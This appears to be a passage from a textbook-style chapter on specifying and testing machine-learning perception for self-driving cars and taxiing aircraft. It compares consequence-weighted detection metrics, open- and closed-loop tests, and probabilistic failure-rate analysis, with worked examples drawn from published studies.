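Averaging can also hide false alarms. The score covers every confidence threshold, but the car has to use just one. If its engineers set that threshold too low, a detector with an excellent score may still make the car brake for advertising boards.

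The overlap between two boxes is also a poor substitute for a distance in metres. Suppose the car estimates the distance to a sign from the width of the sign's box, and the box is 10 per cent too narrow. If the sign is 10 metres away, the estimate will be about 1 metre too long, which is within the limit of 1.2 metres. If the sign is 80 metres away, the estimate will be about 9 metres too long, although the overlap is the same.

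Paterson and colleagues say that developers have to justify the required score of 0.90 by showing that meeting it satisfies the three original requirements. For the third, they propose to calculate distances from the video and show that an overlap poor enough to miss the required score also breaks the 1.2-metre limit. As worded, this is the wrong way round, because a detector that puts signs in dangerous places could still pass. Developers need to show that any detector that breaks the limit would also miss the required score. It would be simpler to test the three requirements separately and keep mean average precision for comparing candidate models.

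The same example also requires the detector to reach 0.90 across listed ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, damage to the sign and how much of the sign is hidden. If the team applies this to each condition separately, good results in sunshine cannot make up for failures in dense fog. At the airport, the same approach would expose the faded signs, as long as someone had listed fading as a condition. But testing conditions together quickly increases the number of cases. The six features in the stop-sign example have three or four levels each, which makes 1,728 combinations.

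### Tracing the numbers in practice

Few published methods explain how to turn a system requirement into a numerical requirement on the model. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025) surveyed the literature in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* and found a lack of concrete solutions for tracing model requirements back to system requirements. Much of the research on machine learning and requirements is about using models to manage requirements, and industry has not widely adopted the tools researchers propose. Even AMLAS, the six-stage method used in both the wildfire and stop-sign examples, requires developers to derive and justify requirements on the model but gives no detailed procedure for doing so.

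The survey also describes how a requirement on a learned model depends on the people who label the data. A requirement to detect 95 per cent of pedestrians, for example, depends on what they count as a pedestrian. In one experiment, people labelled the same set of web pages twice, four weeks apart, and on average their second labels agreed with their first only 81 per cent of the time. If the labels for a safety requirement were that unstable, a measured score of 95 per cent would be little evidence that the model met it.

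Aviation standards bodies have begun to work on the problem. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft process for developing and certifying aeronautical products that use AI. Pai reports that parts of the sign-detection work have informed the committees preparing such standards.

Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, attempt a complete chain of requirements, from system to model, for a function that keeps a car in the centre of its lane on a US highway. The system requirement is that the car leaves the safe part of the road less than once in 100 million hours. To achieve this, the perception software may misjudge the car's sideways position by more than 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames with a probability of at most 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. The lane-detection model,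 in turn, needs an accuracy of at least 0.889, a recall above 0.910 and a precision above 0.995.

The limit on consecutive frames guards against persistent errors, which the independence assumption hides. The car can tolerate an error in one frame, but an error that lasts for 143 frames, about 1.4 seconds judging by the study's other figures, can take it out of its lane. Shahbeigi and colleagues also hold that developers must eliminate any failure that a particular kind of input reliably triggers, because a low average error rate is no protection when that input appears. The same rule would require the airport team to deal with the faded signs.

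The accuracy figure has weaker support. Shahbeigi and colleagues assume that errors tend to persist, model this with a growth factor of 1.05 per frame, and conclude that the model may be wrong in at most 2.7 per cent of frames, an accuracy of 0.973. The published outline is hard to follow, since a probability that starts at 0.027 and grows by 5 per cent a frame passes 1 after 75 frames. The researchers then lower the required accuracy to 0.889, citing other protections in the system and the results of offline tests. This allows about four times as many errors, and they do not say how much of the increase each protection justifies. Using test results to lower the requirement is risky, because a team whose model scores 0.89 has an obvious reason to decide that 0.889 is enough.

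The study also turns the limit of 0.66 metres on the sideways error into the same limit on the model's mean squared error, which should be in square metres. A mean squared error of 0.66 square metres corresponds to a typical error of about 0.81 metres, which exceeds the original limit. Readers can find this mistake because the study publishes both requirements and links them. Developers given only the final figure would have had nothing to check it against.

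## Choosing test metrics that weigh errors by their consequences

A requirement that a detector find 95 per cent of the objects around a car does not specify which 5 per cent it may miss. Suppose a test drive contains 1,000 objects and two detectors each find 950 of them. One misses 50 parked cars at the far end of a car park. The other misses 49 of those cars and a pedestrian stepping off the kerb ahead. Both have a recall of 0.95 because recall counts every object equally. Mean average precision combines counts of the same kind.

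In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) examined three detection systems on recorded drives and found that 65 to 93 per cent of the errors fell below the thresholds they had set for a critical error. A developer can therefore raise an average score considerably by correcting errors that would hardly have affected the car.

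Engineers have three ways to make a score reflect the consequences of errors. They can set weights by hand, pass the errors through the software that acts on them, or assign a penalty to each kind of error.

### Weights set by hand

Many driving researchers use the nuScenes detection score, named after a public collection of 1,000 recorded drives in Boston and Singapore. Half of the score is mean average precision, and the other half measures how accurately the detector estimates the position, size, heading, speed and other attributes of the objects it finds. Including speed helps because a self-driving car needs an accurate speed for the vehicle ahead, but the score still doesn't depend on where a missed object was.

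Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, weight each missed object by its criticality times its severity. Criticality runs from 0 to 1 and depends mainly on the time T, in seconds, until the car would hit the object:

C = 1 / (1 + e^(3(T − 2.5)))

This formula gives 0.99 at one second, 0.5 at 2.5 seconds and 0.01 at four seconds. Similar formulas cover near misses and vehicles behind, and only the highest value counts. A pedestrian who could reach the car within four seconds gets a value of 1, because they can change direction abruptly. Severity also runs from 0 to 1 and comes from statistical models of real accidents, which account for speed and, for pedestrians, age.

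The score for a scene is

S = 1 − (16w₀ + 4w₁ + w₂ + …) / (16c₀ + 4c₁ + c₂ + …)

where c is an object's criticality and w is its weight, which is zero if the detector finds it. The worst miss comes first and counts sixteen times. In an invented scene, a detector finds nine parked cars with a criticality of 0.1 each and misses a pedestrian with a criticality of 1 and a severity of 0.9. Its recall is 0.9, but S is 1 − 14.4/17.2, or about 0.16. Gamerdinger and colleagues show the same effect in a simulated scene where the detector misses a car approaching from the left. Over 28 frames S falls from 0.74 to 0.04, while the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93.

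The formula behaves oddly when the missed object is the only one in the scene. The object's criticality appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels out, so S is 1 minus the severity, whether the collision is one second away or four.

EPSM builds on a score that Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, which they first presented at a conference in 2020. They tested three detectors on a simulated motorway. One found 23 per cent of the objects and had a safety score of 0.14. Another found only 4 per cent but scored 0.19, because it found more of the vehicles that mattered for safety. Both scores are in the lowest of five bands, "insufficient", so neither detector was usable by this measure.

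The bands depend heavily on the designers' judgement. A score of 0.5, described in both papers as a low probability of minor injuries, is "good" in the older paper but "bad" in EPSM. Neither paper compares its scores with how often a car that relied on the detector would crash, and EPSM's tests used simulated sensors instead of real detectors.

Kaul and colleagues make their weights easier to check by expressing them in physical units. For a missed object, they calculate how hard the car would have to brake to avoid it. If the car approaches a stationary object at v metres a second from R metres away, and takes 0.3 seconds to react, the necessary deceleration is

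a = v² / (2(R − 0.3v))

At 14 metres per second, a missed car 60 metres ahead requires a deceleration of 1.8 metres per second squared, which is comfortable braking. If the car is only 20 metres ahead, the required deceleration is 6.2 metres per second squared, which is an emergency stop. An engineer can compare these figures with what the brakes can do.

The calculation still needs a rule to decide which objects the car might hit. The rule Kaul and colleagues used had no lane information, and about 90 per cent of the missed cars it marked as critical in the nuScenes recordings were not in the car's path. They recommend using the scores to find failures worth a closer look, not to replace tests in which the car drives.

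### Passing errors through a planner

Someone who sets weights by hand has to guess how the car would respond to each error. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, calculate the response with a planner, the software that chooses the car's path. Their metric is called planning KL-divergence, or PKL, and works as follows:

1. Train a neural network to predict where a car will go, given a map and the true positions of nearby objects over the past two seconds. Philion and colleagues used about 1.2 million trajectories from nuScenes.
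2. Give this planner the true objects in a test scene. For a series of moments up to four seconds ahead, it outputs the probability that the car will be in each 30-centimetre square around its present position.
3. Give it the objects that the detector reported in the same scene, and record the new probabilities.
4. Measure how much the two sets of probabilities differ at each moment, add up the differences, and average the totals over all scenes.

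The difference in the last step is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p ln(p/q)

where p is the probability of a square given the true objects, q is its probability given the detected ones, and the sum covers all squares. A perfect detector scores 0, and higher values are worse.

Suppose the car can only drive on or stop, and the planner gives these options probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 when it receives the true objects. If the detector misses a car parked behind the vehicle, the probabilities stay the same and D is 0. If it reports a phantom car in the lane ahead, the probabilities might swap, and D is then 0.9 ln 9 + 0.1 ln(1/9), or about 1.76. The second error therefore counts for more, although nobody specified in advance that objects ahead matter more.

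Philion and colleagues recruited people online, showed them pairs of flawed detections on which PKL and the nuScenes score disagreed, and asked which detection in each pair was more dangerous. Participants agreed with PKL 79 per cent of the time. However, some comments suggested that participants had not understood the task, and the survey measured people's impressions of danger rather than crashes.

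The choice of metric matters most when the candidates are all good. Guo, Caesar and colleagues (2020), in *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics*, calculated PKL for every entry in the nuScenes detection competition. Its rank correlation with mean average precision was 0.93 over all entries, so either metric would separate good detectors from bad ones. Among entries with a mean average precision above 0.45, the correlation was only 0.47, so the two metrics could easily rank two leading detectors in opposite order.

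PKL also depends on how difficult the driving is, so a better score doesn't necessarily mean that the detector is working better. For the most accurate of three detectors that Guo and colleagues studied closely, mean average precision fell from 0.65 over all scenes to 0.39 at night, but PKL improved from 0.65 to 0.25. They suggest that planning is easier at night because the scenes contain fewer objects, especially pedestrians.

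Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2024) point out in *Object criticality for safer navigation* that PKL measures distance from a reference plan, which is not the same as danger. They tried keeping every detection of an object that could endanger the car, regardless of the detection's confidence score. In one scene, this restored a bus that the usual confidence threshold had removed, and the planned path became safer. But it also kept many false detections, so the mean PKL over ten recorded sequences rose slightly, from 79 to 81 at best. A team that relied on PKL would have rejected the change without learning that it made the path safer in the scene with the bus.

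### From a changed plan to a lost advantage

Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, object that the size of a change in the car's behaviour is a poor guide to how serious its consequences are. A wide detour around a phantom traffic cone changes the car's path more than a slight swerve into a real cone, but has less serious consequences. Their metric, TIP, therefore uses the planner's utility function, which rates possible actions for safety, comfort, legality and progress.

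The calculation begins with a*, the action the planner would choose if it had the true objects. For each alternative action a, it finds how far a* is ahead of a, first with the true objects and then with the detected ones. TIP is the largest fall in that lead:

TIP = min over a of { [U(q, a*) − U(q, a)] − [U(p, a*) − U(p, a)] }

Here U is expected utility, p is the true scene, and q is the detected scene. The result is zero if the error does not reduce a*'s lead, and negative otherwise.

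In Li and Yang's example, a cone stands to one side of a car's path, and the car can drive on or brake hard. Hitting the cone has a utility of −10 and braking −5. In reality the car would miss the cone, so driving on has a utility of 0, which is 5 more than braking. If the perception software places the cone in the car's path, the utility of driving on drops to −10, which is 5 less than braking. The difference has fallen by 10, so TIP is −10, and the car brakes unnecessarily.

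If the software instead gives a 40 per cent probability that the cone is in the way, driving on has a utility of −4, which is still better than −5 for braking, so the car correctly drives on. A metric based only on the car's behaviour would record no error, but TIP is −4, because driving on's lead over braking has shrunk from 5 to 1. TIP is therefore useful for finding errors that nearly changed a decision, but it does not measure the utility lost through an error. That loss is zero here, and in the original example it is 5, from needless braking, not 10.

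TIP also reflects what a particular car can do. Li and Yang simulated a car that travels at 14 metres a second, brakes gently and needs about 30 metres to stop. TIP gave the worst score to missing a stationary obstacle 30 metres ahead, where the car could only just have stopped in time. At 20 metres, the car would have hit the obstacle even if it had detected it. PKL and a distance-weighted metric gave the worst scores to missing the nearest obstacles. Passengers may have reason to disagree with TIP's ranking, because by the example's figures, detecting the obstacle at 20 metres would reduce the impact speed from 14 metres a second to about 9. The score reflects that difference only if the utility function includes impact speed.

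Ten drivers also gave their opinion on which scene was more dangerous in pairs where the metrics disagreed. Their opinions matched TIP rather than the nuScenes score in 82 per cent of cases, and TIP rather than PKL in 61 per cent.

### Whether the scores predict driving

Testing whether a detection score predicts driving performance requires driving the same car with detectors of different quality. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) did this in the CARLA simulator in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*. They trained eight kinds of detector on laser scans and saved each one halfway through training and at the end, giving 16 detectors. Each detector supplied detections to the same planner on 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres in heavy traffic. They counted collisions and recorded CARLA's driving score, which combines the share of the route completed with penalties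 for collisions and traffic violations.

They then correlated each detection metric with the results. The figures below are absolute values, so 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship.

| Detection metric | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes detection score | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Average precision | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Average displacement error | 0.78 | 0.77 |

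The displacement error is the average distance between the path planned from the true objects and the path planned from the detected ones. It is a planner-based metric like PKL, but simpler. Schreier and colleagues did not test PKL or TIP, which was only just appearing, so their result doesn't show that either is worse than average precision.

Average precision with each object weighted by the inverse of its distance from the car predicted collisions best, with a correlation of 0.96. The same weighting lowered the correlation with the driving score. Schreier and colleagues explain that it favours cars that drive defensively, which have fewer collisions but also complete less of the route. A simple hand-set weight can therefore work very well once the team has decided whether it cares more about avoiding collisions or completing the route.

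Schreier and colleagues caution that all the results come from one planner, and another might rely on different properties of the detected objects. They also note that the driving score is a fairly crude measure of good driving.

The number of detectors is also small. With 16 independent data points, a 95 per cent confidence interval for a correlation of 0.85 runs from about 0.62 to 0.95, and these points are not fully independent because they come in pairs. The order of the first two metrics in the table could well be due to chance. Including half-trained detectors also widens the range of quality, which tends to raise every correlation. Metrics that rank detectors similarly over a wide range of quality may still rank the best ones differently, as happened in the nuScenes competition.

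The detection scores also came from the same drives as the collisions. The relationship between scores and collisions will probably be weaker when a team tests a detector on recordings made by a different car with a different detector.

Nobody appears to have repeated the study directly. The nearest check is *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which reports how well detection metrics correlated with the collision rate in the team's own earlier simulation. Average precision reached a correlation of 0.70 and the nuScenes score 0.81, both lower than in Schreier's study. The team's own metric reached 0.93. It adds a check that the detected box covers the real object as seen from the car and is not farther away than the object. This result supports weighting errors by hand, but the metric's designers ran the test, and an independent group might find a smaller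 advantage.

The standard scores are a reasonable first filter for a detector. Schreier and colleagues computed them in about four minutes, whereas driving one detector around the routes took three days. For whole planners, however, *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) found no significant correlation between a planner's distance from a recorded path and its simulated driving score.

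### Putting a price on errors

A car encounters too many situations for its designers to decide in advance how heavily to weigh every error. Many medical decisions are simpler, because the doctor either treats a patient or does not. The doctor can say how likely the illness must be before treatment is worthwhile, and that threshold determines how much a false alarm should count relative to a missed case.

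Call that probability the threshold t. A doctor who sets it at 10 per cent is indifferent about treating ten patients of whom one is ill. The benefit to the one ill patient must therefore equal the harm to the nine healthy ones, so each needless treatment costs a ninth as much as a necessary one gains. In general the ratio is t/(1 − t). Net benefit uses it to combine the two kinds of result into one number:

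net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × t/(1 − t)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, and n is the number of patients. Vickers and Elkin introduced the measure in 2006, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025).

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill. Model A finds 80 of them and raises 300 false alarms. Model B finds 70 and raises 150. Both give only yes-or-no answers, so these counts do not change with t.

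| Policy | Ill patients treated | Healthy patients treated | Net benefit at t = 2% | Net benefit at t = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow model A | 80 | 300 | 0.074 | 0.047 |
| Follow model B | 70 | 150 | 0.067 | 0.053 |
| Treat everyone | 100 | 900 | 0.082 | 0 |
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a threshold of 10 per cent, model B is better. It misses ten more ill patients than model A but spares 150 healthy ones from treatment, and at this threshold 150 needless treatments do as much harm as 16.7 necessary ones do good. The difference in net benefit, about 0.007, is equivalent to finding seven more ill patients per 1,000 with no extra false alarms.

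At a threshold of 2 per cent, a needless treatment does only a forty-ninth as much harm as a necessary one does good. Treating everyone is better than following either model, so the hospital would do best to buy neither. By the same formula, treating everyone is best up to a threshold of about 3.2 per cent, model A from there to 6.3 per cent, model B up to about 32 per cent, and treating nobody above that.

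Which model is better therefore depends on the treatment. A cheap tablet with few side effects might justify a threshold of 2 per cent, and an operation might need 40 per cent. As in the cancer-screening example, accuracy does not show which policy is best. Treating nobody is the most accurate policy in the table, and treating everyone is the least accurate, even though it is the best policy at a threshold of 2 per cent.

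Different doctors and patients may prefer different thresholds, so analysts plot net benefit over a range of thresholds in a decision curve, with lines for treating everyone and treating nobody. Most models output a probability, so the number of patients they flag also changes with the threshold. *Robust and Explainable Bicuspid Aortic Valve Diagnosis Using Stacked Ensembles on Echocardiography* (2026) gives a decision curve for a model that detects a heart-valve defect in ultrasound images. The model was better than treating everyone only at thresholds above about 23 per cent, partly because the defect was common among the patients in the study. In a clinic where few patients had the defect, treating everyone would have a lower net benefit, so the study's curve would be misleading.

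Some familiar scores are averages over such curves. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) shows that this score amounts to a weighted average of rescaled net benefit over all possible thresholds. If every doctor who will use the model has a threshold between 5 and 20 per cent, most of that average covers thresholds that none of them use. The paper proposes averaging over only the relevant range.

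Net benefit treats every true positive as equally valuable. If early cancers are more curable than late ones, a model that finds mainly late cancers can score the same as one that finds mainly early ones, so the team has to count early and late cancers separately.

### Training for the decision

If a team can calculate the loss an error causes, it can also train the model to reduce that loss. Decision-focused training does this by minimising the loss that results from acting on the model's output, rather than a general measure of error. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) applies the idea to medical scores, using net benefit as the objective.

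Liao and colleagues added a term to the training objective of SparseDrive, a model that both detects objects and plans a path. The term gives more weight to the part of each object nearest the car. On recorded scenes, the share of planned paths that led to a collision fell from 0.111 to 0.078 per cent, averaged over ten training runs. The nuScenes detection score fell only slightly, from 52.4 to 51.5. However, the weights were set by hand and did not depend on a particular planner's decisions.

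A model trained to optimise one decision may not suit another. Suppose developers train a model to decide which patients should get a treatment, with a risk threshold of 10 per cent. The training objective doesn't reward distinguishing a 20 per cent risk from a 60 per cent risk, because the doctor treats both patients. If the hospital later wants to use the model for an operation with a threshold of 40 per cent, it may be useless, whereas a model trained to estimate risk accurately would need only a new threshold.

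The same can happen in a car. Li and Yang's planner never reverses, so a missed car behind the vehicle had no effect on TIP. When they calculated TIP with the planner from Philion's study, which sometimes reverses, missed cars behind could affect the score. Training a detector against the first planner would not reward finding those cars, and the detector would become dangerous as soon as another team added a reversing manoeuvre. Li and Yang ask for a thoroughly tested planner and warn against comparing scores from different planners. Developers who train on such a score also need to consider retraining the detector whenever the planner changes.

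## Testing the model inside the running system before release

Developers can calculate most detection scores from recordings. This is called open-loop testing because the model's outputs do not change what it receives next. For example, the next recorded image is the same whether or not a detector misses a pedestrian. In a closed-loop test, the system acts on the model's outputs, so the next image depends on what the system did.

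Suppose a model steers a car from camera images and points it half a degree too far to the right. In a recording of a careful driver, every image shows the car in the middle of its lane, so the error stays at half a degree. When the model drives at 14 metres a second, the same error moves the car about 12 centimetres sideways every second. A car with 85 centimetres to spare leaves its lane after seven seconds unless the model steers back. Careful drivers seldom drift, so the model may never have learned to do this. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that training data contain few recoveries. Some errors do correct themselves. For example, a detector that misses a pedestrian in one image may find them in the next.

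A second difficulty is that other road users in a recording respond to the car that made it, not to the model. If the model cuts in front of another car, that car keeps to its recorded path and the manoeuvre can look safe, whereas a real driver might brake or swerve. Safe braking can also look dangerous. If the model brakes earlier than the recorded driver did, the car behind keeps to its recorded speed and may run into it.

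The controller, which turns a planned path into steering and braking, also introduces faults. With a delay of a tenth of a second, a car moving at 14 metres a second travels another 1.4 metres before it responds.

### From recordings to supervised driving

Teams usually start with tests that need few resources and move to ones that need more. These tests do not become steadily more realistic, because a test can have real inputs without real consequences, or the reverse.

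| Test | Inputs | Effect of the model's outputs | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Recorded | None | What would have happened next |
| Closed-loop simulation | Simulated | They move a simulated car | Whether the real world behaves like the simulator |
| Hardware in the loop | Simulated, sent to the real computer | They move a simulated car through real electronics | The same |
| Shadow mode | Live | None | What would have happened next |
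| Supervised trial | Live | They move a real car until someone intervenes | Rare failures, and what the intervention prevented |

Replaying recorded sensor data shows whether a model handles real input, and the team can repeat the test exactly after every change. In simulation, the team can test how the system responds to a child running into the road a thousand times without endangering anyone.

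Hardware-in-the-loop tests connect the computer that will go into the car, and sometimes its brakes or steering, to a simulator that supplies sensor signals in real time. They expose faults that don't appear in a simulation on a workstation. For example, a detector might take 50 milliseconds per image on the workstation but 120 on the car's computer, which also runs other programs. If images arrive every 100 milliseconds, the detector falls further behind with each one.

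In shadow mode, the new model runs beside the live system and receives the same inputs, but nothing acts on its outputs. This reveals missing data, unfamiliar inputs and delays that a cleaned test set leaves out. The team can also count disagreements, such as moments when a driving model would have braked and the human driver did not. The team needs to investigate each one, because the driver may have taken a risk or the model may have detected an obstacle that wasn't there.

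A hospital can test a warning model by running it on current patients without showing the warnings to anyone. Treatment makes it harder to compare the warnings with patients' outcomes. If the model flags a patient whom doctors were already treating, and the patient recovers, a simple count records a false alarm even though the warning was right.

Supervised trials let the whole system act while a trained person stands ready to take over. They are the only tests in the table with both live inputs and real consequences, but they are slow. By the same calculation as for the airport signs, a team needs about 30,000 hours without a failure to show that failures happen less than once in 10,000 hours, and after a substantial change to the software, the earlier hours may no longer count as evidence. The team also can't observe what would have happened without an intervention, such as whether a car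 would have stopped by itself if the safety driver hadn't braked. Engineers can rebuild the scene in a simulator and let the car continue, but the result is only as reliable as the simulator.

### Whether a score on recordings predicts driving

Because closed-loop tests cost much more, developers would like to know when they can rely on recordings. The usual open-loop score for a planner is the distance between its planned path and the path the recorded driver took. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2024), Zhiqi Li and colleagues showed that a good score can be weak evidence of driving ability. They matched the best scores on nuScenes with a small network that received only the car's own speed and acceleration and had no view of the road.

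That study, from May 2026, compares published open-loop results with results from Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test in the CARLA simulator with 220 short routes and other road users who react to the car. Bench2Drive uses the same kind of driving score as Schreier's study, with penalties multiplied together. A car that finishes the route but runs a red light (0.7) and hits another vehicle (0.6) scores 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42.

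The study compared seven planners and found that path error does not predict the driving score, reporting a rank correlation of −0.36 between the two. A perfect predictor would give −1, because a smaller error should go with better driving. The correlation calculated from the study's table is only about −0.14, but with seven planners neither value is distinguishable from zero. UniAD had the smallest path error and the second-worst driving score.

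NAVSIM is a benchmark that tries to get more out of recordings. The planner receives a recorded scene and plans a single four-second path. A simple simulation moves the car along that path while everyone else keeps to their recorded movements. The score for the scene is

score = NC × DAC × (5 TTC + 5 EP + 2 C) / 12

NC covers collisions that are the car's fault and DAC covers leaving the drivable area. Either can reduce the whole score to zero. The other terms are time to collision, progress and comfort. A car that is safe and comfortable but has a progress value of 0.6 scores (5 + 3 + 2)/12, or 0.83.

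Across eight planners, the rank correlation between the NAVSIM score and the driving score was 0.90. These are the five with the highest NAVSIM scores:

| Planner | NAVSIM score | Collision avoidance (NC) | Progress (EP) | Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 98.6 | 91.3 | 83.0 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 99.5 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
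| VADv2 | 89.3 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 98.1 | 81.8 | 73.9 |

SafeDrive avoided collisions best of the eight planners and ranked third on NAVSIM, but its driving score on Bench2Drive ranked only fifth. The study's explanation is that SafeDrive is too cautious, since a slow car loses little in a four-second test but can miss a green light, fall behind and run out of time over a whole route. This is plausible, but the table does not support it well. VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt had lower progress values than SafeDrive and still got higher driving scores. Those scores also come from a version of Bench2Drive that reports slow driving separately instead of deducting points for it. Testing the explanation would require checking where SafeDrive lost its points.

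The correlation of 0.90 is also based on only eight planners, so its 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from roughly 0.5 to 0.98. For the five planners in the table alone, the correlation is 0.6, so NAVSIM is better at weeding out poor planners than at choosing between good ones, much like the detection scores in the nuScenes competition. The same planner's driving score can also vary by about five points between runs, and most published scores come from a single run. The improvement from −0.36 to 0.90 may not be due entirely to the better metric, since the two figures come from different sets of planners and different versions of the driving score.

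Tests on recorded data seem to predict driving performance better when the candidates are versions of one model. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) at the self-driving company Waymo trained models of different sizes on up to 447,000 hours of human driving. As they used more computing power for training, the models' prediction error on recorded data fell along a smooth curve. When each model drove in 30-second simulated scenarios, the number of failed scenarios fell along a similar curve.

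A scenario counted as failed if the car collided, or if it made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. The closed-loop measure therefore partly rewards imitation, which is also what the models learned from the recordings, and it can fail a car for making better progress than the human. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives some independent support from another simulator, where collisions and departures from the road became rarer as the training data grew. For models that imitate human drivers, the gains levelled off after about 20,000 scenes.

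*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* cites Waymo's work as evidence that the relationship between open-loop and closed-loop results breaks down across different architectures. Waymo's experiments used a single architecture, so they can't show whether it does. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found a mismatch because they compared models that differed in design, size and training objective at once. A team can reasonably use recorded data to choose between a smaller and a larger version of its planner, but it should return to closed-loop tests when it changes the design.

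### Calculating the system's failure rate

If a model's outputs fall into a few categories, a team can calculate how often the system will fail instead of driving it thousands of times. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) describes the method. It starts with the confusion matrix for a car's object detector, which records how often the detector reports each kind of object for each kind actually present. The controller's rules determine what the car does after each report. The matrix and the rules together give a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the present one. Standard software can then calculate how likely the chain is to meet a written requirement.

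In one example, a car approaches a stretch of pavement and must stop just before it if a pedestrian is there. The road is divided into cells, and the car can change its speed by one cell per step. When a pedestrian is present, the detector reports a pedestrian 10 times in 15, some other object twice and nothing three times. The car slows down when the detector reports a pedestrian or an object, and speeds up when it reports nothing. It stops completely only when the detector reports a pedestrian.

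A car that starts at ten cells a step has to slow down at every step to stop in time. For nine steps either kind of report will do, and at the last step the detector must report a pedestrian:

P(stops correctly) = (12/15)⁹ × 10/15 ≈ 0.09

A car that never exceeds one cell a step needs only the last report to be right, so it stops correctly with a probability of 0.67. Both cars use the same detector. Badithela and colleagues also varied the detector's precision and recall. Higher recall made the car more likely to stop for a pedestrian, but also more likely to stop when there was none, so maximising either measure could not satisfy both requirements.

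Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) applied the same idea to a real network, TaxiNet, in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*. TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system, uses a camera image to estimate an aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line of a taxiway. A controller then steers the aircraft straight ahead or turns it. On 11,108 test images, the network got the heading right 70 per cent of the time.

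Two steps are enough to show how a failure can develop. Suppose the aircraft is on the centre line and heading straight:

1. The network reports a leftward heading with probability 0.304 and a central position with probability 0.842. That combination makes the controller turn right. With a few rarer combinations, the probability of a needless right turn is 0.266.
2. The aircraft is now to the right of the line and heading right, and another right turn would take it past the permitted angle of 35 degrees. The network would have to misread both position and heading, which leads to a second right turn with probability 0.037.

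The probability of both is 0.266 × 0.037, or about 1 per cent. Needless left turns add almost nothing, because the network recognises a leftward heading 96 per cent of the time and the controller can correct it. It recognises a rightward heading only 52 per cent of the time.

The method also lets engineers try out changes to the system. Păsăreanu and colleagues added a check that rejects images the network is likely to get wrong. The check rejects 18 per cent of images, and the system takes another image each time. Given the error rates for the remaining images, the probability of two mistaken right turns falls to about 0.4 per cent.

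Multiplying the probabilities for each step assumes that the misreadings are independent, and poor light breaks that assumption just as faded paint did for the airport signs. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) split TaxiNet's test images into bright and dark ones in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*. Heading accuracy was 91 per cent in bright images and 54 per cent in dark ones. For an aircraft that almost always starts centred and straight, the worst-case probability of straying too far from the line within 40 steps was 0.03 in bright light and 0.55 in the dark.

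When Watson and colleagues pooled all the images, the result was 0.31. That figure assumes the light around the aircraft changes at random from one step to the next, which doesn't happen at any airport. They warn against taking the absolute figures too literally, because their model of the aircraft is very simple. The difference between the results in light and dark is more useful, since it could lead a team to restrict the system to daylight.

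In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) calculated how often an emergency braking system would prevent a crash, then checked the result in simulated driving. They based the calculation on how often a detector found a stationary car at various distances, which they measured using 181,000 images. In 500 runs towards the car in the CARLA simulator, the system crashed 330 times.

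With the plain detection rates, the calculated range never contained the true probability of avoiding a crash. The rates were uncertain because they came from a finite sample, and Cleaveland and colleagues had grouped the distances into bands, even though a detector's performance changes within a band as the car gets closer. When they added margins to the rates to allow for both problems, the calculated range contained the true probability every time. The margins also made the range wider, especially when the bands were wide. The error table is therefore a good way to compare designs, but a team that wants to quote a failure rate also needs the margins.

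### Searching for failures in simulation

Most simulated drives are uneventful, so engineers also search for the ones that go wrong. They choose which conditions to vary, such as a pedestrian's speed, the moment the pedestrian steps out and the height of the sun. After each run, a search program records how close the car came to breaking a requirement and uses the results to pick the next run. Testing 20 values of each of these three conditions in every combination would require 8,000 runs, or more than five days at a minute each. If the car passes closer to the pedestrian as the sun gets lower, the program can choose more runs with low sun and may find a collision within an hour.

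Engineers can study the examples these searches produce. They can repeat a crash, replacing the detector's output with the true positions of all objects. If the car now stops, the detector was at fault, and if it still crashes, the planner or the brakes need attention.

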